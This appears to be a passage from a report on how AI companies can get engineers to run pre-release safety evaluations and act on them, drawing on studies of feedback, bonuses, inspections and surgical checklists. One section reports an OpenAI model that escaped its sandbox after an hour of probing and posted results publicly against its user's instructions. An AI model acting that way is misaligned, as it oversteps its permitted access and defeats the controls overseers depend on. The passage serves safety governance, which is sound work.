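There are no comparable trials with developers, but interviews and surveys suggest that colleagues influence them too. In 2014, Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill reported on interviews with 42 professional developers about security tools, which search code for vulnerabilities. Whether developers adopted a tool depended on the people around them and on how they heard about it. Some trusted well-known developers on the internet as much as their own colleagues.

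The same group then tried to measure these influences. In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015), Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues surveyed developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists. The strongest predictor of using security tools was agreement with the statement "I have seen what others do using security tools". Each extra point of agreement on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of use by 4.46. The figure was 4.37 for "My superiors expect me to use security tools", but only 1.49 for working on software where security is very important.

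The large figures probably exaggerate the influence of colleagues, because someone who uses a tool is more likely to notice others using it. How the researchers recruited participants may also have strengthened the link between using tools and seeing others use them. In the sample from companies, 130 of 194 people never used security tools. To find more users, the researchers recruited from mailing lists about such tools, where only two of 61 people never used them. Members of those lists have probably seen many other people use the tools, whether or not that is why they started.

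Still, the survey suggests that colleagues rarely see each other's safety practices, a problem that a company can fix with little effort. If an engineer prevents a leak by leaving the weights where they are, her colleagues can't see that the way they can see a new feature. Witschey and colleagues suggest demonstrations and pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together. A team could spend ten minutes of its weekly meeting watching one member investigate a strange score.

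Assal and colleagues describe how such contact might change a developer's reasons for acting. Their scale runs from developers who take precautions because a manager presses them or an audit is coming to those who care about users or enjoy producing secure code. Working with colleagues on security problems can move people along this scale, because it makes them more competent and makes them feel part of a team that values security. One participant, by contrast, said the testers at his company knew nothing about the code and simply sent it back marked as failed. He called the relationship between the two teams bad.

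This account fits what the 13 participants said, but nobody has tested it by changing how teams work. In smaller firms, people outside the team may matter as much as colleagues. In *Secure Software Development as a Social Practice*, Fiddi (2025) found from 25 interviews that developers had to negotiate security with clients who might withdraw their money. In a large AI company, the product team waiting for a model may have similar influence.

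### Champions

Software companies often try to spread security practices by appointing champions. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) analysed webinars in which practitioners recommend champions as a way to help developers and security specialists share knowledge, but it didn't measure whether champions change what developers do.

Champions could plausibly help because developers may listen more readily to a colleague who has to meet the same deadlines than to a security team. Security specialists told Larios-Vargas and colleagues that most developers see security teams as bringers of bad news. The medical trials offer some indirect support, since feedback had larger effects when it involved a champion whom the recipient already knew. Those champions helped to deliver feedback, so a company that only adds "safety champion" to someone's job title can't expect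 the same result.

The role can also backfire if colleagues leave the work to the champion. To prevent this, champions can sit with an engineer who is rerunning a crashed test, but they shouldn't run it themselves. Champions also need time set aside for the role. If they have to fit it around a full workload, the people who care most will have the least time, and they will probably give up first.

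### Managers and safety climate

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation really prioritises safety, especially when it conflicts with speed. Companies measure it with surveys. An AI company might ask engineers whether they agree with the statement "My manager would accept a delay to investigate a failed test".

In industry, teams with better safety-climate scores tend to have fewer accidents, but this doesn't prove that a better climate prevents accidents. An accident can lower the score, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt think less of their company's priorities. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. A third factor may also affect both climate and safety. For example, a team with a generous schedule has time for evaluations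 and a good opinion of its manager. And if the same survey asks about climate and behaviour, people who like their employer may give flattering answers to both.

Testing whether managers make a difference requires changing what they do, as the psychologist Dov Zohar did with line supervisors in a study published in 2002. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor, and each supervisor received a weekly figure showing how often safety had come up. Senior managers also saw the figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority. Unlike supervisors in a comparison group, these supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Their workers wore earplugs more often and had fewer minor injuries.

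Zohar and Tal Polachek followed this with a randomised study in 2014. Supervisors in one group received two sessions of feedback on how well they combined safety and productivity in everyday conversations, based on reports from seven to nine workers per supervisor. Safety climate and independent safety audit scores improved in this group but did not change in the control group. Workers' own reports of safe behaviour also improved in the first group, but they changed in the control group too, so the audits are the more convincing evidence.

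Both studies took place in industrial workplaces, where supervisors see their workers every day and can notice a missing earplug. A manager at an AI company can't spot a skipped evaluation as easily, but she does talk to engineers about releases. The company could ask several engineers on each team what their manager last asked them about a release, then show her how often their answers mentioned test results. It should combine the answers so she can't identify anyone, because some engineers will be afraid to speak up.

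A manager's casual remarks may matter more than a formal policy. If she asks "When can we ship?" every day but "What caused the test failure?" only once a quarter, engineers can tell that she cares more about shipping.

### A feedback note to one engineer

Here is a note that the company could send to an engineer who often releases models without complete tests:

> Four of your last ten release requests had complete test results for the right version. Among engineers who release similar models, the top quarter had them for at least nine out of ten. The first gap to close is the coding agent's network tests, which were missing when you asked to deploy it to staff. In three of the six incomplete cases, the tests crashed and nobody reran them. Before your next request, start the tests two days early and rerun any that crash. Mei on your team fixed the same crash last month and has kept Thursday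 at 2 p.m. free to go through it with you. If you couldn't get computing time, or if we miscounted, please reply. Only you receive this note.

| Part of the note | Reason for including it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of your last ten" | It concerns her own work and a practice where she can improve a lot | Differences between medical trials |
| "The top quarter" | It gives her a high standard and leaves out the company's discouraging 40% | Trials that tested peer comparison directly; the choice of top performers rests mostly on differences between trials |
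| "The gap to close first" | It directs her to the most dangerous omission | Direct comparisons within trials |
| "Start the tests two days early" | It is a plan that fits the cause in the logs | Differences between trials |
| "Mei on your team" | She can discuss the problem with someone she knows | Differences between trials |
| "If you couldn't get computing time" | The cause may be outside her control | No trial, but COM-B suggests asking |
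| "Only you receive this note" | It avoids humiliating her | The antibiotic emails also went to individuals, but nobody tested a public version |

An engineer who already tests every model needs a note that does more than compare them with their colleagues. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households learned how their electricity use compared with their neighbours' average. Those that had been using less than average began to use more, unless the message also included a smiling face as a sign of approval. A sentence of thanks from the release manager could similarly keep a careful engineer from testing less.

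Small samples are a bigger problem for engineers than for doctors. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial each had about 68 relevant visits in 18 months, whereas an engineer might make ten release requests in a year, so the difference between four complete requests and six may be luck. The company can instead use a measure based on more frequent events, such as the share of strange scores that the engineer investigated. That measure also remains useful if a coding agent starts the tests for everyone.

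## Rewards, penalties and inspection

An engineer can ignore a feedback note without consequence. To add pressure, a company can tie her bonus or promotion to the same figures, punish her for breaking a rule, or inspect her work. These measures act mainly on motivation. At the company with 60 missing evaluations, they could directly affect the 12 that an engineer could have run but never started. In the 30 cases where she couldn't get computing time, a penalty would be unfair and do no good.

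Material incentives did much better on average than sanctions in the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues, but each scheme's result depends on what it pays for.

### What to pay for

| A bonus can reward | In its favour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An act: she ran the full test suite before asking for approval | She controls it, and the logs show it at once | She does it without looking at the result |
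| An outcome: no incidents this quarter | It is what the company wants, and she can choose the method | Luck decides, or she hides incidents |
| A person | Her own effort affects her pay | Colleagues stop helping each other |
| A team | People pool their skills, and nobody has to work out who fixed what | Some members do nothing, or press others to keep quiet |
| A level: 95% of releases tested | Teams that are already careful get credit | Teams far below the level give up |
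| An improvement: ten points more than last quarter | Every team has a chance | A bad start pays |

Rare outcomes are a poor basis for pay. Suppose a careful team has a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless team has a 6% chance. If the company pays a bonus for a year without a serious incident, 98% of careful teams will get it, and so will 94% of careless teams, even though their risk is three times as high.

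Penalties take few resources while everybody complies, and they show that the company is serious about a rule. They suit deliberate breaches, such as copying weights to a private drive after a warning, better than honest mistakes, which the company often hears about only from the person who made them. That person may keep quiet to avoid a penalty. Inspection can find problems that nobody reports, and a good inspector can also explain how to fix them. But it takes skilled staff, who can look at only some of the work.

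### A bonus for fewer security warnings

In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The students worked in 14 teams, each building a multiplayer game for Android phones over three periods of a month or more. A student could earn 200 ordinary points and up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise the final mark by one grade. Everyone in a team got the same bonus.

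Eight teams earned their bonus points based on results from security scanners, programs that search code for patterns linked to vulnerabilities. The other six earned theirs based on results from SonarQube, which checks general code quality. Both groups saw both sets of results, so they had the same information. The median density of security issues was 0.05 per line of code in the security group and 0.08 in the SonarQube group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034).

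The security bonus rewarded improvement. At the end of the second and third periods, the researchers divided a team's issue density by its density one period earlier and applied this formula:

bonus = 10 × (1 − ratio), rounded to a whole number

A ratio above 1 earned nothing. The table shows what the formula would pay four imaginary teams.

| Team | Density before | Density after | Ratio | Bonus |
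|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes some of its issues | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 4 |
| Starts carelessly, then cleans up | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.3125 | 7 |
| Was careful from the start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixes nothing but adds 600 clean lines to 1,000 lines with 80 issues | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 4 |

The first three teams end with equally secure code, but the careless team earns the most and the careful team earns nothing. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious signs of gaming in the records of code changes. However, the students never learned the exact formula, which made it harder to exploit. Engineers whose pay depended on the formula would soon work it out.

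The other group's bonus depended only on how many issues remained. A team got ten points minus one for every ten remaining issues, so a team with 20 issues got eight points. Under this formula, teams gain nothing by starting with many issues, but a team that inherits a large, messy program has little hope of earning much. A company that prefers to pay for improvement can take the starting figure from logs that predate the announcement, when teams had no reason to make that figure look bad.

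The result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers assigned two whole course sections to each of the two bonuses, and did not assign them at random. Only one of the four instructors taught under both conditions, so a difference between instructors could look like an effect of the bonus.

The groups also differed before anyone could earn a bonus. The researchers estimated by regression that, after the first period, the teams' server programs averaged about 18 issues in the security group and 56 in the other group. Some students may have been careful early because they knew a bonus was coming, but the two groups may also have been different to begin with. The gap in density hardly changed afterwards. Once the analysis allowed for the period and for whether code ran on the server or the phone, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.28).

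The security group's bonus rewarded improvement, but the group did not clearly improve more than the other one either. The average ratio for server code was 4.91 in the security group and 2.73 in the other. Rass and colleagues define a ratio above 1 as a rise in issue density, yet they interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater effort. A few teams that started with almost no issues could have produced such high averages.

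Scanner results were the measure of success, and nobody tried to break into the finished games. Much of what the scanners counted may have had little to do with security. In a small preliminary study, 136 of the 168 issues in two projects came from Detekt, a general quality checker for the programming language Kotlin. Detekt doesn't check Java, the language of 11 of the 14 server programs, which may be partly why the server code looked clean.

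The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company can automate the measurement behind a bonus, but weak evidence that the bonus made the code safer. The participants were also students without formal security training who were working for marks, and experienced engineers may respond differently to money.

### Bonuses for low injury counts

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, an independent panel later found that workers there had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The bonuses gave workers another reason to keep quiet, though they may not have caused that fear.

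Experts who spoke to GAO expected workers to hide injuries most often when the injury is minor and the reward is large. Team rewards can make this worse, because if one report costs ten people their bonus, the injured worker's nine colleagues would also prefer that she not report it.

The research is less clear than the experts' views. The US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that measured how safety incentives affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' impressions of how often people reported injuries, and those impressions may be wrong.

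In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,020 apprentice carpenters how often workers on their current site reported injuries. Frequent reporting was about a quarter more common on sites that rewarded individuals or crews for low injury counts. These sites were also more likely to coach workers on safety, so they may have been better run in general. The carpenters disagreed about rewards. One thought prizes were the only thing that worked, while another described crews saying, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

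Discipline was much more clearly associated with under-reporting. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that workers reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% on other sites. This is also only a correlation, but fear is a plausible cause. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that fear was a common reason for not reporting. Across those studies, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. In one study, some construction workers said they would rather take a bonus for avoiding lost time than file a claim.

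*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* describes a way to detect such under-reporting. When an insurance scheme gave farms a financial incentive to reduce claims, the number of claims fell, but the number of injuries that disabled someone for at least 30 days did not. Serious injuries are hard to hide, so the farms were probably reporting fewer of the minor ones. An AI company can make a similar comparison. If engineers report fewer incidents after a new bonus is introduced, but automated searches of transcripts find as many as before, the bonus is probably suppressing reports.

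The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has changed its position on these bonuses. In a law-firm blog post, Downs and Conn quote its former head, David Michaels, as saying that OSHA "strongly disapprove[s]" of prizes for not reporting injuries. A later memo, OSHA (2018), allows employers to withhold a bonus after a reported injury if they take adequate precautions to keep workers willing to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough when workers would lose a large reward by reporting. The memo also suggests rewarding workers who identify hazards, training all workers in their right to report, and measuring how willing they are to report.

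OSHA always permits rewards for reporting near misses. These rewards give workers no obvious reason to hide problems, although one of GAO's two studies, on rewards for safe behaviour, found no effect on reporting. Paying for each report could also attract trivial ones.

Managers may favour low injury counts because customers do. GAO estimated that among manufacturers whose customers asked for injury rates before signing a contract, 38% paid bonuses for low rates, compared with 13% of those whose customers didn't ask. AI companies could also be tempted to reward low incident counts if customers start to compare them.

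### Random inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections help, because inspectors usually visit workplaces where something has gone wrong, and accidents tend to become less frequent after a bad spell anyway. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't.

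Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, and the researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. Logged injuries could therefore rise after an inspection just because firms recorded more of them. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. An AI company that starts inspecting incident records should likewise expect reports to rise at first, and shouldn't punish teams for the increase.

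The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list the regulator had sampled from, so they found comparison firms themselves, and these may have differed from the inspected firms in ways the data didn't show. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

A larger study used a real lottery to compare workplaces that OSHA drew for inspection with those it did not. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 American workplaces with high injury rates. Those drawn had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, and the estimated reduction at those OSHA actually visited was 4%. Chance could explain these differences (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson,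 Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection in the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. One reason the estimates differ is that many workplaces not drawn in the lottery were inspected later, so a simple comparison understates the benefit.

Inspections are worthwhile even at the lower estimate of their effect. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries, or roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

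An AI company can use the same method, but these figures don't carry over directly because an internal inspector has less power than a regulator who can issue fines. Each week, the company could draw a few releases at random and have someone from another team check that the tests ran on the right version and that the recorded diagnosis matches the transcripts. If it draws one release in ten, an engineer with ten releases a year has a 65% chance of at least one inspection that year. The company can also inspect every release of its most dangerous models, but it still needs the random sample to learn how good the work is overall and to keep engineers working on other models from assuming that nobody will look.

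Knowing that an inspection might come could improve work that no inspector sees, but the Californian study didn't measure this. It also can't separate the effect of possible penalties from the effect of the inspectors' advice.

### Whether rewards crowd out professional motivation

Many engineers test their models because they think it is part of doing the job well. If the company starts to pay them for it, they may come to see testing as something they do for money and stop when the money stops, an effect economists call crowding out.

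There is good evidence that rewards can make people less inclined to do a task for its own sake. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments, most of which gave people an interesting task such as a puzzle. When people were later free to do something else, those who had expected a prize or payment spent less time on the task than those who had expected nothing. Praise increased the time people spent on it.

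Penalties can backfire too. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently felt they were paying for a service, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting.

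But rewards often work without this side effect. Deci and colleagues found no such loss of motivation for dull tasks. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues found that people's interest in a task still predicted how well they did it when they also had an incentive. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while interest better predicted the quality of their work. Blood donation is a good test because donors help strangers and might resent payment. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed 19 incentives that blood services had offered and found that 18 had increased donations.

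The risk that a reward will reduce engineers' motivation probably depends on the task. Few engineers enjoy rerunning a crashed test, so there is little enjoyment for a reward to undermine. Working out why a model got a strange score is more like the puzzles in the experiments, so public credit and enough time are safer than cash. The day-care study is a reason to avoid small penalties for serious omissions. If releasing an untested model costs a team 5% of its bonus, the team may decide the release is worth it. When a test is essential, it is better to block the release until the test is done than to fine the team for skipping it.

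### Promotions, targets and release bonuses

Ordinary pay and promotion rules already affect safety work, even if nobody designed them to. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers who used generative AI in their work or products. One said they couldn't get promoted without a launch and that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

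In the accompanying survey of 303 people in product roles, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% said it wasn't clear what responsible use meant. A bonus won't help people who don't know what would earn it, so the company has to first define the behaviour it will reward.

Smith and colleagues found that respondents who reported clear incentives at work were more likely to say they did demanding tasks such as audits and tests for bias. They found no significant link between incentives and less demanding precautions, such as protecting private data. This makes sense because an individual can protect data alone but needs an employer's support to spend weeks on an audit. However, the answers are self-reports, few respondents were engineers, and companies that reward audits probably also provide staff to carry them out.

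Microsoft has changed such rules on a large scale. In 2024, after a US government review board had severely criticised its security, the company made security part of every employee's performance review and tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. This gives an engineer an answer when her manager asks why she spent a week on a security problem. But a criterion that covers everyone from lawyers to programmers is necessarily vague, and managers can satisfy it by writing a friendly sentence in each review. For the three practices, a company can be more specific:

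| Common rule | What it encourages | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion depends on the number of launches | Avoiding anything that delays a launch | A launch counts only with complete evaluations, and a well-founded decision to stop one counts as much |
| Target: at most two incidents a quarter | Not reporting the third | Target: engineers report most of the incidents that a later search finds |
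| Target: tests for every release | Running tests that nobody reads | The same target, with random inspection of the diagnoses |
| Bonus for releasing by a fixed date | Ignoring a strange score in the last week | Time spent on a recorded safety investigation extends the deadline |

Release bonuses need the most care because they add pressure just when evaluations are due. Suppose each of ten engineers will get $20,000 if their model is released by 30 June. On 28 June, one of them sees a strange score that would take a week to investigate. If she reports it, she costs the team $200,000, and the score may be a formatting error. No reward for good testing is likely to match that sum. If the bonus deadline moves by a week, she can report the score without costing anyone their bonus. Someone outside the team who doesn't share in the bonus should have to approve the extension, since otherwise any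 team that is running late could use a strange score as an excuse for more time.

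## Getting evaluations run and acted on

If the deadline for an engineer's bonus can move by a week, the engineer can report a strange score without losing the bonus. Someone then has to decide what to do with the model, but many evaluations never lead to a decision. Evaluating a model before release involves five steps, often carried out by different people, and each can fail for its own reasons.

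| Act | How it can fail | Lever that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Start the tests | The engineer forgets, or thinks her model is too small to need them | The pipeline starts them automatically |
| Run them properly | The tests are broken, out of date or badly set up | A team with time to maintain the test suite |
| Finish before the decision | The tests wait in a queue behind training runs | Reserved computing time, and a gate that holds the release until they finish |
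| Read the result | Everyone assumes that somebody else has read it | One named person who records a verdict |
| Change course after a failure | The launch is on Friday | Consequences agreed in advance, and waivers that leave a record |

### An invented example with 120 models

Suppose a company has 120 models due for evaluation in a year. A real company could get its own figure from its logs.

| Stage | Models | Lost at this stage |
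|---|---|---|
| Due for evaluation | 120 | |
| Tests start | 90 | 30 |
| Tests finish before the decision | 72 | 18 |
| Somebody reads the result | 60 | 12 |
| The model fails | 6 | None (the other 54 passed) |
| The failure changes a decision | 2 | 4 |

Automatic triggering suits the first loss, while reserved computing time and a gate suit the second. Naming a person to read the results could recover the 12 that went unread. The last four need someone with the authority to delay a release and a rule about what a failure means.

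Acting on known failures would change more decisions than fixing the stage where the most models are lost, which is starting the tests. If the company acted on every failure it already knew about and left the earlier stages alone, the number of changed decisions would rise from two to six. If the pipeline instead started the tests for all 120 models and nothing else changed, tests for 96 would finish in time, somebody would read 80 of the results, and eight of those would show a failure. At the old rate of one in three, only two or three of those failures would change a decision.

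It would still miss some dangerous models. Nobody read a result for 60 of the 120 models, and if those would fail at the same rate as the others, six more would fail. The number could be higher, because a team in a hurry may skip the tests for the models that most need them.

Some of the four failures that changed nothing may have been false alarms. If so, the company should be able to find a note written at the time explaining what was wrong with the test. Without one, it can't tell a false alarm from a failure that somebody ignored.

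### Starting the tests and keeping them useful

To start tests automatically, a company has to define what triggers them. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. With a rule like this, an engineer doesn't have to judge whether her own model is important enough to test. The company can build the rule into the pipeline so that saving a release candidate starts the tests.

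Automatic tests still crash, and the pipeline can rerun those that do, but it shouldn't rerun tests that the model failed. Running the whole suite on an early version of the model a few weeks before the deadline also helps, because engineers can see which tests break while there is still time to fix them. The early results can't justify a release, because the final version may behave differently.

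An evaluation suite can also run without errors and still miss a danger. The long-task model that OpenAI withdrew from staff use had gone through evaluations built for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment for running code). This model spent an hour looking for a weakness, got out, and posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on Slack.

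OpenAI says that models that did better on its tests built from such failures also behaved more safely in real use. Before restoring access, it replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is the company's own account of a small set of cases, but the method is easy to copy. Somebody on the evaluation team adds a test after each new kind of failure, repairs tests that raise false alarms and drops those that no longer distinguish between models. Without that work, engineers will learn to ignore the suite as they ignore other noisy alerts.

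### What the surgical checklist achieved

A gate makes a step compulsory, and the best-known evidence on compulsory steps for skilled professionals comes from operating theatres. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical checklist. The team pauses to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items are simple, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting the sponges.

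Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in cities including Toronto, New Delhi and London introduced a surgical safety checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
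|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Both declines in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither decline in Ontario was. The checklist may still have cut the odds of death in Ontario by as much as a fifth, since the odds ratio was 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.80 to 1.03. But the odds of death had fallen by almost half in the eight hospitals, and the Ontario figures rule out a reduction close to that size.

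Perhaps the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the surgical teams knew that researchers were watching them.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer settings. In the four richer ones it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The explanation that matters most for AI companies is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape doubted those reports and argued that the hospitals had received too little help to introduce the checklist properly. Nobody had watched the operations, so he couldn't show that this was the cause. Elsewhere, Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at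 a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. The teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks, and no team did all of them.

A randomised trial supports the checklist itself. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals introduce it in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, though the fall in deaths across both hospitals could have been due to chance. The studies suggest that a checklist can help when a team actually goes through it, but that ordering teams to use one doesn't ensure they will.

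Even in the successful 2009 study, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. A company that introduces a release checklist should expect people to skip some of it and should measure how much they skip.

### Building a gate that is hard to satisfy on paper

An AI company has an advantage over a hospital because its release tool can check that the full suite finished on the version in the request, so nobody needs to tick a box for that. The company can then limit its questions to what software can't check, which is whether a person has understood the result.

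It is better to ask an engineer "Which transcript worried you most, and why is the model still safe to release?" than "Have you reviewed the results?" Everybody answers yes to the second question, but she has to do some reading to answer the first. She could have her coding agent write the answer, so the inspectors who check randomly chosen releases should sometimes ask her about it in person. A two-minute conversation will usually show whether she has read the transcript.

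The gate has to come before staff start using a model, as well as before its public release. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that models used by OpenAI staff can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk.

Some releases will have a good reason to go ahead without a complete set of results. An engineer may need to replace a model that is already causing harm, and if the gate has no exception for this, somebody will build a secret way round it. A waiver might look like this:

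> The sandbox test for version 14 of the coding agent crashes on the new servers, so we have no result. Twenty named engineers may use the model without internet access until 5 p.m. on Friday. Their access ends then unless the model has passed the test. Tom asked for this waiver. Priya, who has no share in the release bonus, approved it.

The waiver expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it, and it limits the damage the untested model could do in the meantime. The waiver covers only missing test results. An engineer should need approval from somebody more senior to release a model that has failed a test, because the company then has evidence of danger.

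No researchers have compared AI teams that have such a gate with teams that don't. Its details come from the surgical studies and from what is known about defaults and inspections, so a company should try the gate on a few teams first. For the first month, the tool can record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. If it would have stopped 40 releases because of one broken test, the company can repair the test before engineers come to resent the gate.

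### Who decides

Product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" with the authority to decide alone. Yet engineers often assume that a product manager decides whether a worrying result should delay a launch, because she decides what the team works on and prepares the product for launch. Some of the product managers, mostly in larger organisations, thought that other teams were taking care of responsible AI. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

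If the engineer relies on the product manager and the product manager relies on an earlier approval, a failed test can pass through several people without anyone deciding what to do about it. The remedy is to make one named person responsible for each release decision. That person needs time to read the results and the authority to block the release, and should not share in the release bonus. Others can advise, but the record should show the responsible person's decision and reasons.

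The survey by Smith and colleagues found that the more demanding checks are rare. While 47% of respondents said they had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Most respondents work in ordinary companies that use AI, so the figures don't measure practice at the leading laboratories.

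Adversarial testing was much more common where the employer had a policy on generative AI, with an odds ratio of 14.4. That figure is very uncertain, because only about 43 people in the survey had done such testing. Companies that write policies probably also hire more testers. Still, the result is consistent with the interviews, in which the product managers said they needed leaders to set the standard before they could enforce it.

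One manager described a tool that records every request for data, along with the data's licence and source. Each approved request gets a number that goes into the product's record, and anyone from security or accounting can look it up later. A company could give each evaluation decision a number in the same way.

Whether a failed evaluation can change a decision also depends on when the decision is made. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 and examined 874 reported AI incidents. Like the engineers in the Manchester study, the developers generally knew about the risks, but their safety work was often inadequate during project preparation and model selection. They also lacked concrete guidelines, and some took far more precautions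 than others.

It is easiest for a team to reject a model when it is first choosing one. Three months later, the team has written its software around the model and promised it to customers, so a bad evaluation result threatens that work. The same can happen inside an AI laboratory if a product team plans its launch around an untested model. The named decision-maker should therefore see early results before anyone announces a launch date.

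*Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this pattern in a survey of machine-learning teams. Outside audits, risk assessments and security work were among the least common practices. Teams more often had a set of responsible AI values, which are much easier to adopt than audits. The survey had only 42 usable responses, too few to give reliable percentages.

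### What AI companies promise

The leading companies have all published some version of these steps. This table uses Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies from 2025, but Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around regular public risk reports.

| Company | When it reviews a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before staff use and again before release | Senior leaders, after advice from an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
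| Anthropic | When a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board |
| Google DeepMind | When a model has reached a critical level of capability, before release and before some large-scale internal uses | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI's process is the most recent. 日本時事新聞 describes a review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. Before giving staff a model, OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of staff coding sessions to see how it behaves in them. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews the alarms the model set off during staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. The company says it will stop the training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short.

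The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out this division of roles. The safety group only recommends, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. That makes it clear who is responsible, but the same leaders also answer for the launch schedule and the company's revenue. The board committee exists partly to correct for this.

OpenAI also wants "safety cases", structured arguments backed by evidence about how risky a model is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training, so for now a reviewer there may receive something less rigorous. A safety case could fail the same way as the checklist if reviewers only confirm that the document exists. A good reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument and asks what evidence would refute it.

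### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence on whether AI companies run evaluations and act on the results comes from the companies themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Such a comparison can show which promises are vague or missing, but not whether engineers ran the tests.

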